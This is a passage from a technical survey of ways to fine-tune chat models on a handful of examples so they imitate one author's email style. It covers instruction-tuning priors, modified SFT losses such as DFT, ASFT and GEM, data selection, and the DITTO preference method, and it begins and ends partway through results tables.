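| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 65.6 |

PASS came first or tied for first each time, but in the last row it only equalled random choice. The barrier itself seems to contribute little, since splitting the budget equally among the five abilities, instead of allocating it by barrier, lowered the score by 0.26 to 0.56 points. Doubling the penalty on near-duplicates raised the score by 0.75 points in the one setting where the team tried it.

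The experiments also found many small estimated barriers and a few much larger ones. But the estimates are similarity scores, not nats, so nobody can put them into the formula to check the number of examples it gives. Every run also used at least 5,000 examples, so the results are very weak evidence about fine-tuning on seven emails.

### What instruction tuning adds to the barrier

Wang and colleagues' theory treats the prior as a product of pretraining, but the person with seven emails starts from a chat model. The RLHF objective from earlier gives some idea of what the later stages add. The policy that maximises it is

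$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so for any two answers, RLHF shifts the log odds by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If the reward model scores a stock email one point above the author's and $\beta$ is 0.1, the shift is 10 nats. Real training stops well before it reaches this optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

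Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured gaps of that order. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 trials. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 nats between the two answers, but across their tasks the gap between the model's top two choices ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. These results suggest that 10 nats is not an absurd figure, though they come from single short answers to an unusual request and don't measure the barrier between two writing styles.

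Jang and colleagues also tested when in training the effect appears. They scored models by the distance between the requested distribution and the one the model produced, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. OLMo 2, a model family whose developers release the model from every stage of training, scored 0.24 as a base model and 0.32 after SFT. The distance rose to 0.41 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

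So the effect starts before any preference training. It also appeared in Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its makers say was instruction-tuned with SFT and without RLHF. The distance there rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions did not have the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had that extra pretraining, scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. On this evidence, instruction tuning as a whole strengthens the prior, although the problem is commonly called the "RLHF prior".

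### Steering by examples

A style in an email prompt gives the model far more information than a request for a 70/30 split. The Spectrum Suite of Sorensen and colleagues is closer to the email case. It draws more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, and in many of them the prompt contains one person's earlier answers and the model has to predict the next. As the first section reported, instruction tuning lowered accuracy on these tasks far more often than it raised it, but did more good than harm on ordinary tests of ability. There were only seven gains on the steering tasks, and two of them came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for. The team also tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and kept the best, so a badly chosen format probably doesn't explain the losses.

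The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model can differ more in average loss than in accuracy. One task was to predict a person's answers in the World Values Survey, with up to 21 earlier examples in the prompt. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B was right 40.4% of the time and the base version 42.1%, but their losses were 4.10 and 1.50. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1.7% and 22% for the person's actual answer. The instruction-tuned model put almost all of its probability on its best guess, so its loss was high when that guess was wrong.

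Loss was higher after instruction tuning in all 50 multiple-choice comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. The effect was much weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and lower in 3. So the strength of the effect depends a good deal on how a company trains its models.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations and leave testing them to later work. Instruction tuning may create priors too strong for examples in the prompt to override. It may also train models too much on tasks with a single correct answer, or overfit them to particular benchmarks. A strong prior could explain the overconfidence on survey answers, but the model could also have learned to be certain from thousands of single-answer questions.

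The contrast between steering and ordinary ability may also be less clear than the Spectrum Suite results suggest. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe et al., 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from five families on mathematics and clinical calculations. On grade-school problems with no worked examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base version. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to about four points. Examples in the prompt therefore helped the tuned model recover its ability to solve these problems, although they often failed to help with steering.

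Part of the gap may come from the test, which counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right and so favored models with more varied answers. The base models' 20 attempts each began with a different first token, while the tuned models answered repeatedly. Munjal and colleagues say their comparison cannot show which part of instruction tuning is responsible.

### Can a prompt override the prior?

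In the Spectrum Suite results, instruction-tuned models follow examples in the prompt less well than base models do on many tasks, but they do follow them. This is weaker than the common claim that the RLHF prior is too strong to override. People often make that claim without saying whether they mean by prompting or by fine-tuning, and the Spectrum Suite evidence covers only prompting.

Jang and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to the prompt only reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and a requested distribution from 0.52 to 0.50. When they asked the model to write out the probabilities in a single answer, the distance fell to 0.03. The model could evidently represent the distribution but could not reproduce it one answer at a time.

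*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) finds a similar split with facts. Instruction-tuned models gave less weight than base models to a short statement that contradicted what they had learned, but they still followed a coherent false passage. The same attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens, handled the conflict before and after tuning, with somewhat different weights. Seven complete emails are perhaps more like a coherent passage than a short statement, though they demonstrate a style rather than a fact. In Shaikh and colleagues' small user study, GPT-4 with the author's examples in its prompt did nearly as well as a fine-tuned model.

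### Can fine-tuning override it?

Spectrum Tuning, the remedy that Sorensen and colleagues propose, provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can override the prior. It is SFT on sequences that each contain a task description followed by many examples from the same person or source, in random order. The loss covers only the outputs, and the model must predict each one from the examples before it, so it learns to adjust as examples arrive. On tasks from sources held out of training, the tuned models had lower loss than their base versions in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other.

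The team normally started from base models but also tried the instruction-tuned ones. Losses in the table are scaled so that the normal version's loss is 1.

| Model | Loss on multiple-choice steering tasks | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 1.19 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 2.62 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 0.069 |
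| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 0.069 |

Supervised training removed nearly all of the damage, but it used 38,800 sequences. The only smaller run used 3,900 and started from base models, so the experiment doesn't show how few sequences would have been enough.

Other results seem at first to show that instruction-tuned models resist SFT. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected step-by-step procedures from the web for tasks such as glazing nuts or selling a share of an apartment. They fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 100,000 of these procedures for one epoch. The score is the percentage of 7,000 test procedures in which a model judge finds no failure that would stop the reader from reaching the goal.

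| Model | Base, before and after SFT | Instruction-tuned, before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 → 33.1 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 → 35.2 | 35.3 → 32.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.9 → 26.1 | 30.2 → 22.1 |

Two of the three base models improved slightly, while all three instruction-tuned models got worse. Chang and colleagues think the likely reason is that SFT teaches the model to reproduce one reference text for each goal, but the score accepts any procedure without a serious failure.

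That explanation fits better than a strong prior. If a strong prior had blocked the training, the model would have stayed roughly the same, but the instruction-tuned OLMo changed a great deal. Its answers shrank from an average of 102 tokens to 74, while the reference procedures averaged 97. Chang and colleagues also found that the judge scores longer answers higher. For this model, each extra percentage point of length went with about 1.2% higher odds of passing. If shortening an answer lowers the odds at the same rate, the shorter answers alone would bring the score down from 30 to about 24. So SFT probably did override the model's habits here, and made it worse at the task.

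When fine-tuning barely changes a model, something may be preventing the change, or the model may already do what the examples teach. In *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn questions into database queries on the 9,428 examples of the BIRD dataset. They scored how closely the structure of each model's queries matched that of the test set, with 1 as a perfect match. SFT raised CodeLlama's score by 0.14 to 0.15, but changed the scores of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models by 0.01 at most. Those models had started at 0.66 or 0.67, while the others reached only 0.63 to 0.66 after training. Rafiei and colleagues conclude that the Qwen2.5 models already matched the target.

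The strongest evidence of failed learning comes from facts. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, trained models until the loss converged, then tested them on the training examples. They asked about each example several times as a multiple-choice question with plausible wrong options, and called it unlearned if the model chose the trained answer in fewer than 20% of attempts. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned. Some of these models might have been able to write the answer but not pick it out of a list, since SFT had only trained them to write it.

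Xue and colleagues identify five causes:

- knowledge that the base model lacks
- conflict with what the model learned in pretraining
- contradictions within the training data
- later examples overwriting earlier ones
- too little training on rare or complex patterns

Only the conflict with pretraining counts as a prior barrier here. Xue and colleagues found questions where the base model gave a wrong answer high probability. They then continued pretraining on reference texts about those questions, mixed with ordinary text, and repeated the SFT. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four sets of questions. The same treatment raised accuracy by 9.4 to 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial tests where the model had lacked the knowledge. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but missing knowledge seems to be the bigger problem. These results concern factual knowledge, and a conflict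 over tone may be much easier to overcome.

### Why a habit may be easier to remove than to replace

Other researchers have found that fine-tuned behaviour is surprisingly easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity, a tendency to return towards the pretraining distribution when someone fine-tunes the model further. Their theory treats training as data compression, in which a lower loss on a dataset means a shorter compressed version of it. When a small new dataset disturbs a model, they argue, the fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

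$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\times\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i}\approx\text{constant}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i}$ is how far the model moves away from it. They compare the datasets to springs in series, with pretraining as a very stiff spring and instruction tuning as a soft one. If pretraining used a million times as much data as instruction tuning, the same disturbance would move the model a million times less from its pretraining distribution than from its instruction-tuning distribution. The theory assumes the model learns all the datasets together, but real training goes through them in turn, so the proportions are at best a rough guide.

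In one experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 reviews, and then trained on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews. Models trained on more positive reviews started with more positive output, but their positivity fell faster over the first few negative reviews before the decline slowed. Positivity also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. One explanation is elasticity. Another is that a model further from the new data has a higher loss on it, and so changes faster at the start regardless of its earlier training.

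They also saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers from an earlier or a later one. Training on answers from an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training on answers from a later one in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the training texts were different, and answers from an earlier checkpoint may just be easier to predict.

More generally, a small amount of further fine-tuning can weaken refusals that a company has trained into its model.

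These results count against the idea that later training can hardly change an instruction-tuned model's behaviour. But the seven-email problem is harder than undoing a behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the emails can remove the stock style by favouring some other style, but to teach the author's style they must also distinguish it from every other style that would be an improvement.

Suppose the chat model puts 99% of its prior probability on its stock style and spreads the other 1% evenly over 1,000 other styles, one of which is the author's. Each email adds 4 nats of evidence for the author's style over the stock style. It also adds 3 nats for each of the other 999 over the stock style, because they are all informal and the email fits them fairly well.

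| Emails | Stock style | Author's style | The other 999 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 0.05% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 7 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

Three emails are enough to get rid of the stock style, but by then the author's style has a probability of only 2%, so the model would write informal emails that sound like someone else. The author's style becomes more likely than not after seven emails and reaches 96% after ten.

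The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two kinds of evidence that a single total would hide. The 3 nats that an email adds for any informal style are enough to move the model off its stock style. The 1 extra nat that the email adds for the author's style over other informal styles teaches the model to write like this author. In this example, an email that any friendly colleague might have written helps move the model off its stock style but does almost nothing to teach it the author's style, so someone with a few more emails than they can use would do better to keep the ones that only this author could have written.

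## Supervised training with a changed loss or chosen examples

If SFT copies incidental details from seven emails or leaves the chat model's stock style in place, it may help to choose the examples more carefully or change how training uses them. Researchers have tested many such changes, but mostly on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so it's hard to know which would work for seven.

### A thousand good examples

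In *LIMA*, the best-known argument for choosing examples carefully, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, using the ordinary SFT loss and no RLHF. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), wikiHow and Reddit. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They looked for varied prompts but kept the answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

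Crowd workers then compared the model with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. It also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in.

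Ten examples may still be too few. When the team repeated the training with a 7B model, they needed at least 2,000 examples for stable results. Using up to 16 times as many examples gave no better answers, but this only shows where extra examples stop helping. They also started from a base model, not a chat model, and taught it a manner that is common on the web. Before fine-tuning, a model is probably much less likely to write emails the way one particular person does.

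One result in *LIMA* does involve fewer than a hundred examples. The 1,000 original training examples were all single questions with single answers, and the model often lost track in longer conversations. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% across ten test chats. But the model had already learned the right response style from the 1,000 examples and only had to maintain it over several turns.

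### Choosing from a larger pool

Zhou and colleagues also tested what makes a good training set by training 7B models on 2,000 examples from each source. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the model's average rating by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6.

Later methods try to choose examples automatically. DEITA, for instance, scores each one for quality and complexity and avoids near-duplicates. LESS uses gradients to estimate how much an example would help with a set of reference questions. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* compares PASS with six such methods. In its tests, random selection scored higher than the competing method in 14 of 24 comparisons, and higher than all six when Qwen2.5-7B trained on 10,000 examples. The examples came from five existing instruction datasets,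 so a random sample may already have been fairly good.

For a narrow task, a fraction of the data often gives most of the improvement. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list the statements on which two accounts of an event agree or contradict each other. Training on about 1,700 examples, a tenth of their set, gave a large improvement, and training on about 4,200 scored within three points of training on all 16,916. They didn't try fewer than 1,700. Ordinary SFT also beat DPO and reinforcement learning on this task.

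Someone with only seven emails has no others to choose from. But if they can find a few more, the result on varied prompts suggests picking emails to customers and friends as well as to colleagues.

### Stopping early and changing fewer weights

The simplest fix is to train for less time, but *LIMA* gives a reason to doubt that held-out loss is the right guide to when to stop. Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. Perplexity rose as training went on, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers.

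One explanation is that the loss penalizes overconfidence much more than a reader would. The model described earlier, which opened 99% of emails with "Hey", had almost as high a loss on future emails as the untrained model, even though its greeting would suit the author four times out of five.

Zhou and colleagues therefore chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by looking at its answers to 50 prompts. The prompts needed no reference answers, so the method is practical with very little data. The person with seven emails could train on all seven, save a copy of the model after each epoch, have every copy write the same few emails, and keep the copy they like best. The 50-sample runs in *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* also give a little evidence for early stopping on small sets.

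Another option is to limit which weights can change. LoRA does this, though it doesn't make up for having so little data. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, did nothing to keep the model's output varied in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

### Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

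Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) changes the loss itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by treating SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes its own answers and earns a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. The SFT update is the same as the update for that reward, except that it divides each match by the probability the model gave it. A demonstration the model would almost never have written therefore has an enormous effect, which Wu and colleagues think is why SFT generalises poorly. They cancel the division by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability:

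$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t,\qquad p_t=P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg means "stop gradient": training treats the weight $p_t$ as a fixed number.

Suppose an email ends with "Cheers", and the model gives that ending a probability $p$ of 0.2 and the only alternative, "Best regards", 0.8. The SFT loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the DFT loss is a fifth of that, 0.32. The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each ending, and training changes the scores. With a step size of 1, SFT raises the score of "Cheers" by $1-p$, or 0.8, and lowers the other score by the same amount. DFT moves both by $p(1-p)$, or 0.16. One update therefore takes "Cheers" from 20% to 55% under SFT and to 26% under DFT.

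The gap is much wider for a less likely word. If the model gives the author's sign-off a 1% probability, SFT's push is a hundred times as strong as DFT's. SFT would take the sign-off past 50% in three updates, while DFT would need more than fifty. In a real model many tokens share the same weights, so the numbers would differ.

DFT did much better than SFT in a mathematics experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 problems, and its average score over five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 10,000 code examples, their smallest set. It solved 62.2% of HumanEval problems before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

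The derivation may not explain this success. It concerns the probability of a whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers that way, the average stayed at 15.8, and only the token-by-token version worked.

They also found that the training tokens with very low probabilities after DFT were mostly commas and words like "the" and "let". A model can ignore those and still get the sum right. In an email, though, punctuation and small words are a large part of what makes a person's writing recognisable, and a new style consists mostly of choices to which the model gives low probability. By this reasoning DFT is a poor fit for the seven emails, but Wu and colleagues didn't test writing style. They warn that it may work badly on hard or unfamiliar examples. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to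 30.1%.

### Anchoring the model to its starting point

A KL penalty is a more direct way to limit overfitting. It adds $\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,P_\theta)$ to the loss, where $P_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. For a choice that recurs in every email, such as the greeting, the effect on plain SFT is easy to work out. If a share $q$ of the emails make that choice, and the starting model gives it probability $b$, the loss is smallest at

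$$p=\frac{q+\lambda b}{1+\lambda}$$

This is a weighted average of the examples and the starting model. With seven emails and $\lambda=0.4$, it is like adding 2.8 imaginary emails written by the starting model.

In the earlier example, all seven emails opened with "Hey", the chat model gave that greeting 30%, and the author's true rate was 80%. Plain SFT pushes the rate toward 100%, but with $\lambda=0.4$ the anchored version settles at exactly 80%. Suppose the author also ends every email they write with a phrase to which the chat model gives 1%. The same anchor holds that phrase at 72%, so more than a quarter of the model's emails would lack it. The penalty affects an accident of the seven emails and a real habit that the chat model doesn't share in the same way, so an anchor strong enough to prevent overfitting also preserves the parts of the prior that the emails are supposed to change.

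Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this penalty on SFT and also combined it with DFT. Their combined method, ASFT, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

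| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 examples | Mathematics, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

On the medical questions, SFT with the penalty scored within half a point of the untrained model at both sizes, so the penalty cancelled nearly everything that SFT had taught. In mathematics, the penalty made almost no difference. This fits the idea that such a penalty does the most harm when the examples require changing the model's answers.

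But ASFT has an anchor too, and it learned the most. Zhu and colleagues explain that DFT gives more and more weight to answers the model already finds likely, which makes the model drift, and that the anchor stops the drift. This explains why ASFT beats DFT, but not really why it beats SFT by nearly nine points on medical knowledge, since one would expect both the anchor and the DFT weights to hold learning back. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since Zhu and colleagues report DFT's medical average as 29.2 in one comparison and 26.0 in another with the same starting model. They acknowledge that ASFT still relies on what the model already knows, and they didn't test it on fewer than 10,000 examples.

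The anchor also requires keeping the original model in memory during training, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. With LoRA, the program can recover the original model by switching off the correction, which reduced memory use to 41 gigabytes. Medical accuracy with LoRA was 39.5%, still well above SFT's.

### Keeping the output varied

Another family of losses is designed to preserve entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Li and colleagues give the example of the training sentence "I like coffee". SFT keeps lowering the probability of "tea" in the last position, although "tea" is also sensible there, until "coffee" has all the probability.

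Their loss, GEM, makes the updates shrink sooner. Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that it is equivalent to applying the ordinary SFT loss to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, in which likely tokens are even likelier. The updates shrink sooner because this copy becomes confident before the model does. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the demonstrated token's score when there is one alternative, using the same sharpening for GEM as Li and colleagues.

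| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | DFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

GEM pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds unlikely, which in theory makes it a better choice than DFT for teaching a new style. But it gives only limited protection against learning accidental patterns in a small training set. If six of the seven emails open with "Hey", the target probability for that opening is 78% under GEM and 86% under SFT. If all seven do, the target is 100% under both, though GEM approaches it more slowly.

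Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, which has tens of thousands of prompts. Entropy was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after SFT. The GEM model also forgot less, losing an average of 0.3 points on six general tests, compared with 1.5 for SFT. Its single answers were no better, but it solved 82.5% of programming problems when given 100 attempts at each, compared with 75.5% after SFT.

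Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with focal loss, which gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, the opposite of DFT. In their Alpaca runs, Mistral-12B's Self-BLEU score on short prompts fell from 44.5 with SFT to 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with the combined loss. Quality fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 out of 5.

Focal loss and DFT weight tokens in opposite ways, but both improve on SFT because they were judged on different measures, variety for focal loss and correct answers for DFT. Improving variety can reduce accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the combined loss raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered its average success per attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. The average attempt matters more to someone who wants one good email. None of these experiments measured how closely a model imitates a particular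 writer.

### Rewriting the examples to fit the model

If a training answer contains facts the model doesn't know, SFT may teach the model to state things confidently whether it knows them or not. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) proposes knowledge-aligned SFT, which removes those facts from the answers before training.

The best version, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims, and another model writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

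Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36% of its claims after ordinary SFT and 56% after Recall Rewrite. An overall score that counts every refusal as fully accurate rose from 34 to 76, but much of that gain came from refusals, which rose from 4 to 252. Correct claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, so the model made fewer things up mainly because it said less. On a broader set of 500 topics, where it refused only 55 times, the overall score rose from 74 to 84.

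A controlled test by Becker and colleagues supports this explanation. They built three training sets of 2,079 examples, each with the same prompts and 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims were known to the model. After training on the set with all claims known, the model refused 214 requests for biographies, and evidence supported 52% of its claims. With half known, it refused 13 and evidence supported 40%, about the same as with none known. Partly cleaning a training set of unknown claims may therefore help very little, although the test covered only one model and one dataset.

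All the training sets in this work had at least 2,079 examples, but the idea applies easily to the seven emails. They are full of facts that no model could predict, such as the day of the meeting, and SFT rewards memorising them. Becker and colleagues treat a claim as needing the model's own knowledge only if the prompt doesn't supply it. The person could write "Friday" and "Tom" into the prompt that goes with each email. SFT would then reward memorising these details less, and the model would practise putting given facts into the author's style, which it will have to do for the eighth email.

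## Treating demonstrations as preferred over the model's own output

The methods so far use the seven emails only as text to imitate, so the model gets no examples of what to stop writing. A chat model can supply plenty of those by answering the same prompts in its stock style. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), which Shaikh and colleagues proposed and tested in their email experiments, uses the model's own answers as the bad examples. For each prompt, the training program pairs the person's email with emails the model wrote and labels the person's email as the better one, so the person doesn't have to compare any emails.

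### How DITTO works

DITTO relies on a premise about averages. Let $r(x,y)$ be how much this person likes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_E$ stand for the person's own way of writing. The premise is that for any model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r(x,y)]\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the writer with the highest average reward, so the expert's demonstrations are by definition better on average than the model's output. It doesn't follow that every email the person wrote is better than every email the model writes.

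Training then has five steps.

1. The model goes through ordinary SFT on the seven demonstrations, but only until its loss on a batch falls to about 1 nat per token. At that point it typically gives the next token of a training email a probability of about 37%, so it has picked up some of the style but can't recite the emails.
2. The model writes ten answers to each of the seven prompts.
3. The program ranks the answers to each prompt. The demonstration comes first, then the newest model's answers, then the answers of each earlier version in turn.
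4. The model takes ten training steps on batches of pairs drawn from this ranking, using the DPO loss.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model has taken 40 DPO steps, which makes four rounds.

Each batch has about 24 pairs. In 70% of them (online pairs), a demonstration is preferred over an answer from the current model. In 20% (replay pairs), a demonstration is preferred over an answer from an earlier version of the model. In the other 10% (between-model pairs), an answer from a newer version is preferred over one from an older version.

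Replay pairs keep penalizing habits that the model has already started to drop. In every pair except the between-model pairs, the winner is one of the seven emails, so the loss lowers the probability of everything except those seven texts. The between-model pairs let a recent model answer win, so the loss also rewards emails that aren't copies.

On one large GPU the whole process took about 15 minutes for seven demonstrations, compared with two minutes for SFT alone.

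### The DPO loss

DPO takes a shortcut through RLHF. The previous sections gave the model that maximises the RLHF objective as $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Read backwards, this formula gives the reward that any model implies:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both answers have the same prompt. The usual statistical model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, says that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Putting the implied reward into this and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

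$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the winner relative to the loser, starting from the reference model. In DITTO, the reference is the model after the short SFT, and it stays the same in every round.

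At the start of DPO, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127. The loss pushes on each pair with a strength proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12 between those two margins, so it pushes less on pairs the model already separates.

Shaikh and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a margin of 2 needs a gap of 40 nats. Suppose the reference model gives one of the author's emails, 200 tokens long, a log-probability of −200, and gives a stock email −100. If training moves them to −180 and −120, the author's email has gained 20 nats and the stock email has lost 20, so the gap is 40 nats and the loss is 0.127. But the stock email is still 60 nats more probable than the author's. The loss depends on how far each text's log-probability has moved from the reference model's, so it can be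 low while the model's old style is still more probable.

### What the generated pairs add

Ten answers to each of seven prompts make 70 answers per round, or 280 over four rounds. Pairing each answer with the preferred demonstration for its prompt gives 280 demonstration pairs. Answers from different rounds can also be paired with each other. There are six ways to choose two of the four rounds and, for each prompt, 100 ways to pair a newer answer with an older one, which gives 6 × 100 × 7 = 4,200 between-model pairs.

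Training uses only a small part of these pairs. Forty batches of 24 contain 960 pairs, and no more than about 96 of those are between-model pairs. In nearly all the rest, a demonstration is the preferred output, so each of the seven emails is preferred more than 120 times.

Shaikh and colleagues give the larger amount of data as one reason why DITTO beats SFT. DITTO does create many pairs, but all their information about the author still comes from seven texts. If the author sometimes puts a joke in the postscript but none of the seven texts has one, adding more model answers can't teach the model this habit. If the model happens to write such a joke, it becomes part of the losing email.

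The answers do contain information about the model. SFT corrects the model only at points in the author's own text, so it gives no direct training on what to do after "I hope this message finds you well", which the author never wrote. DPO trains on emails the model produces, which should help with the compounding errors described earlier.

Judging by the formula, though, this help doesn't come immediately. Suppose the model opens 30% of its emails with "Hey", and training pushes down whatever greeting the model writes. This lowers the score of "Hey" by 0.7 in 30% of cases and raises it by 0.3 in the other 70%, so the score doesn't change on average. The same is true of every other feature. At a margin of zero, the average DPO update is therefore a scaled-down SFT update.

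The model's answers start to matter once the model has moved away from the reference. DPO then pushes hardest against the answers whose probability has risen most since the short SFT, which limits whatever the model has begun to overdo. This could explain much of why DITTO copes better with seven emails than SFT does.

### Results for twenty writers

The main experiment trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the twenty writers, starting from Mistral 7B Instruct. The comparison included SPIN, an earlier method that also trains a model against its own answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, as judged by GPT-4.

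| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 |
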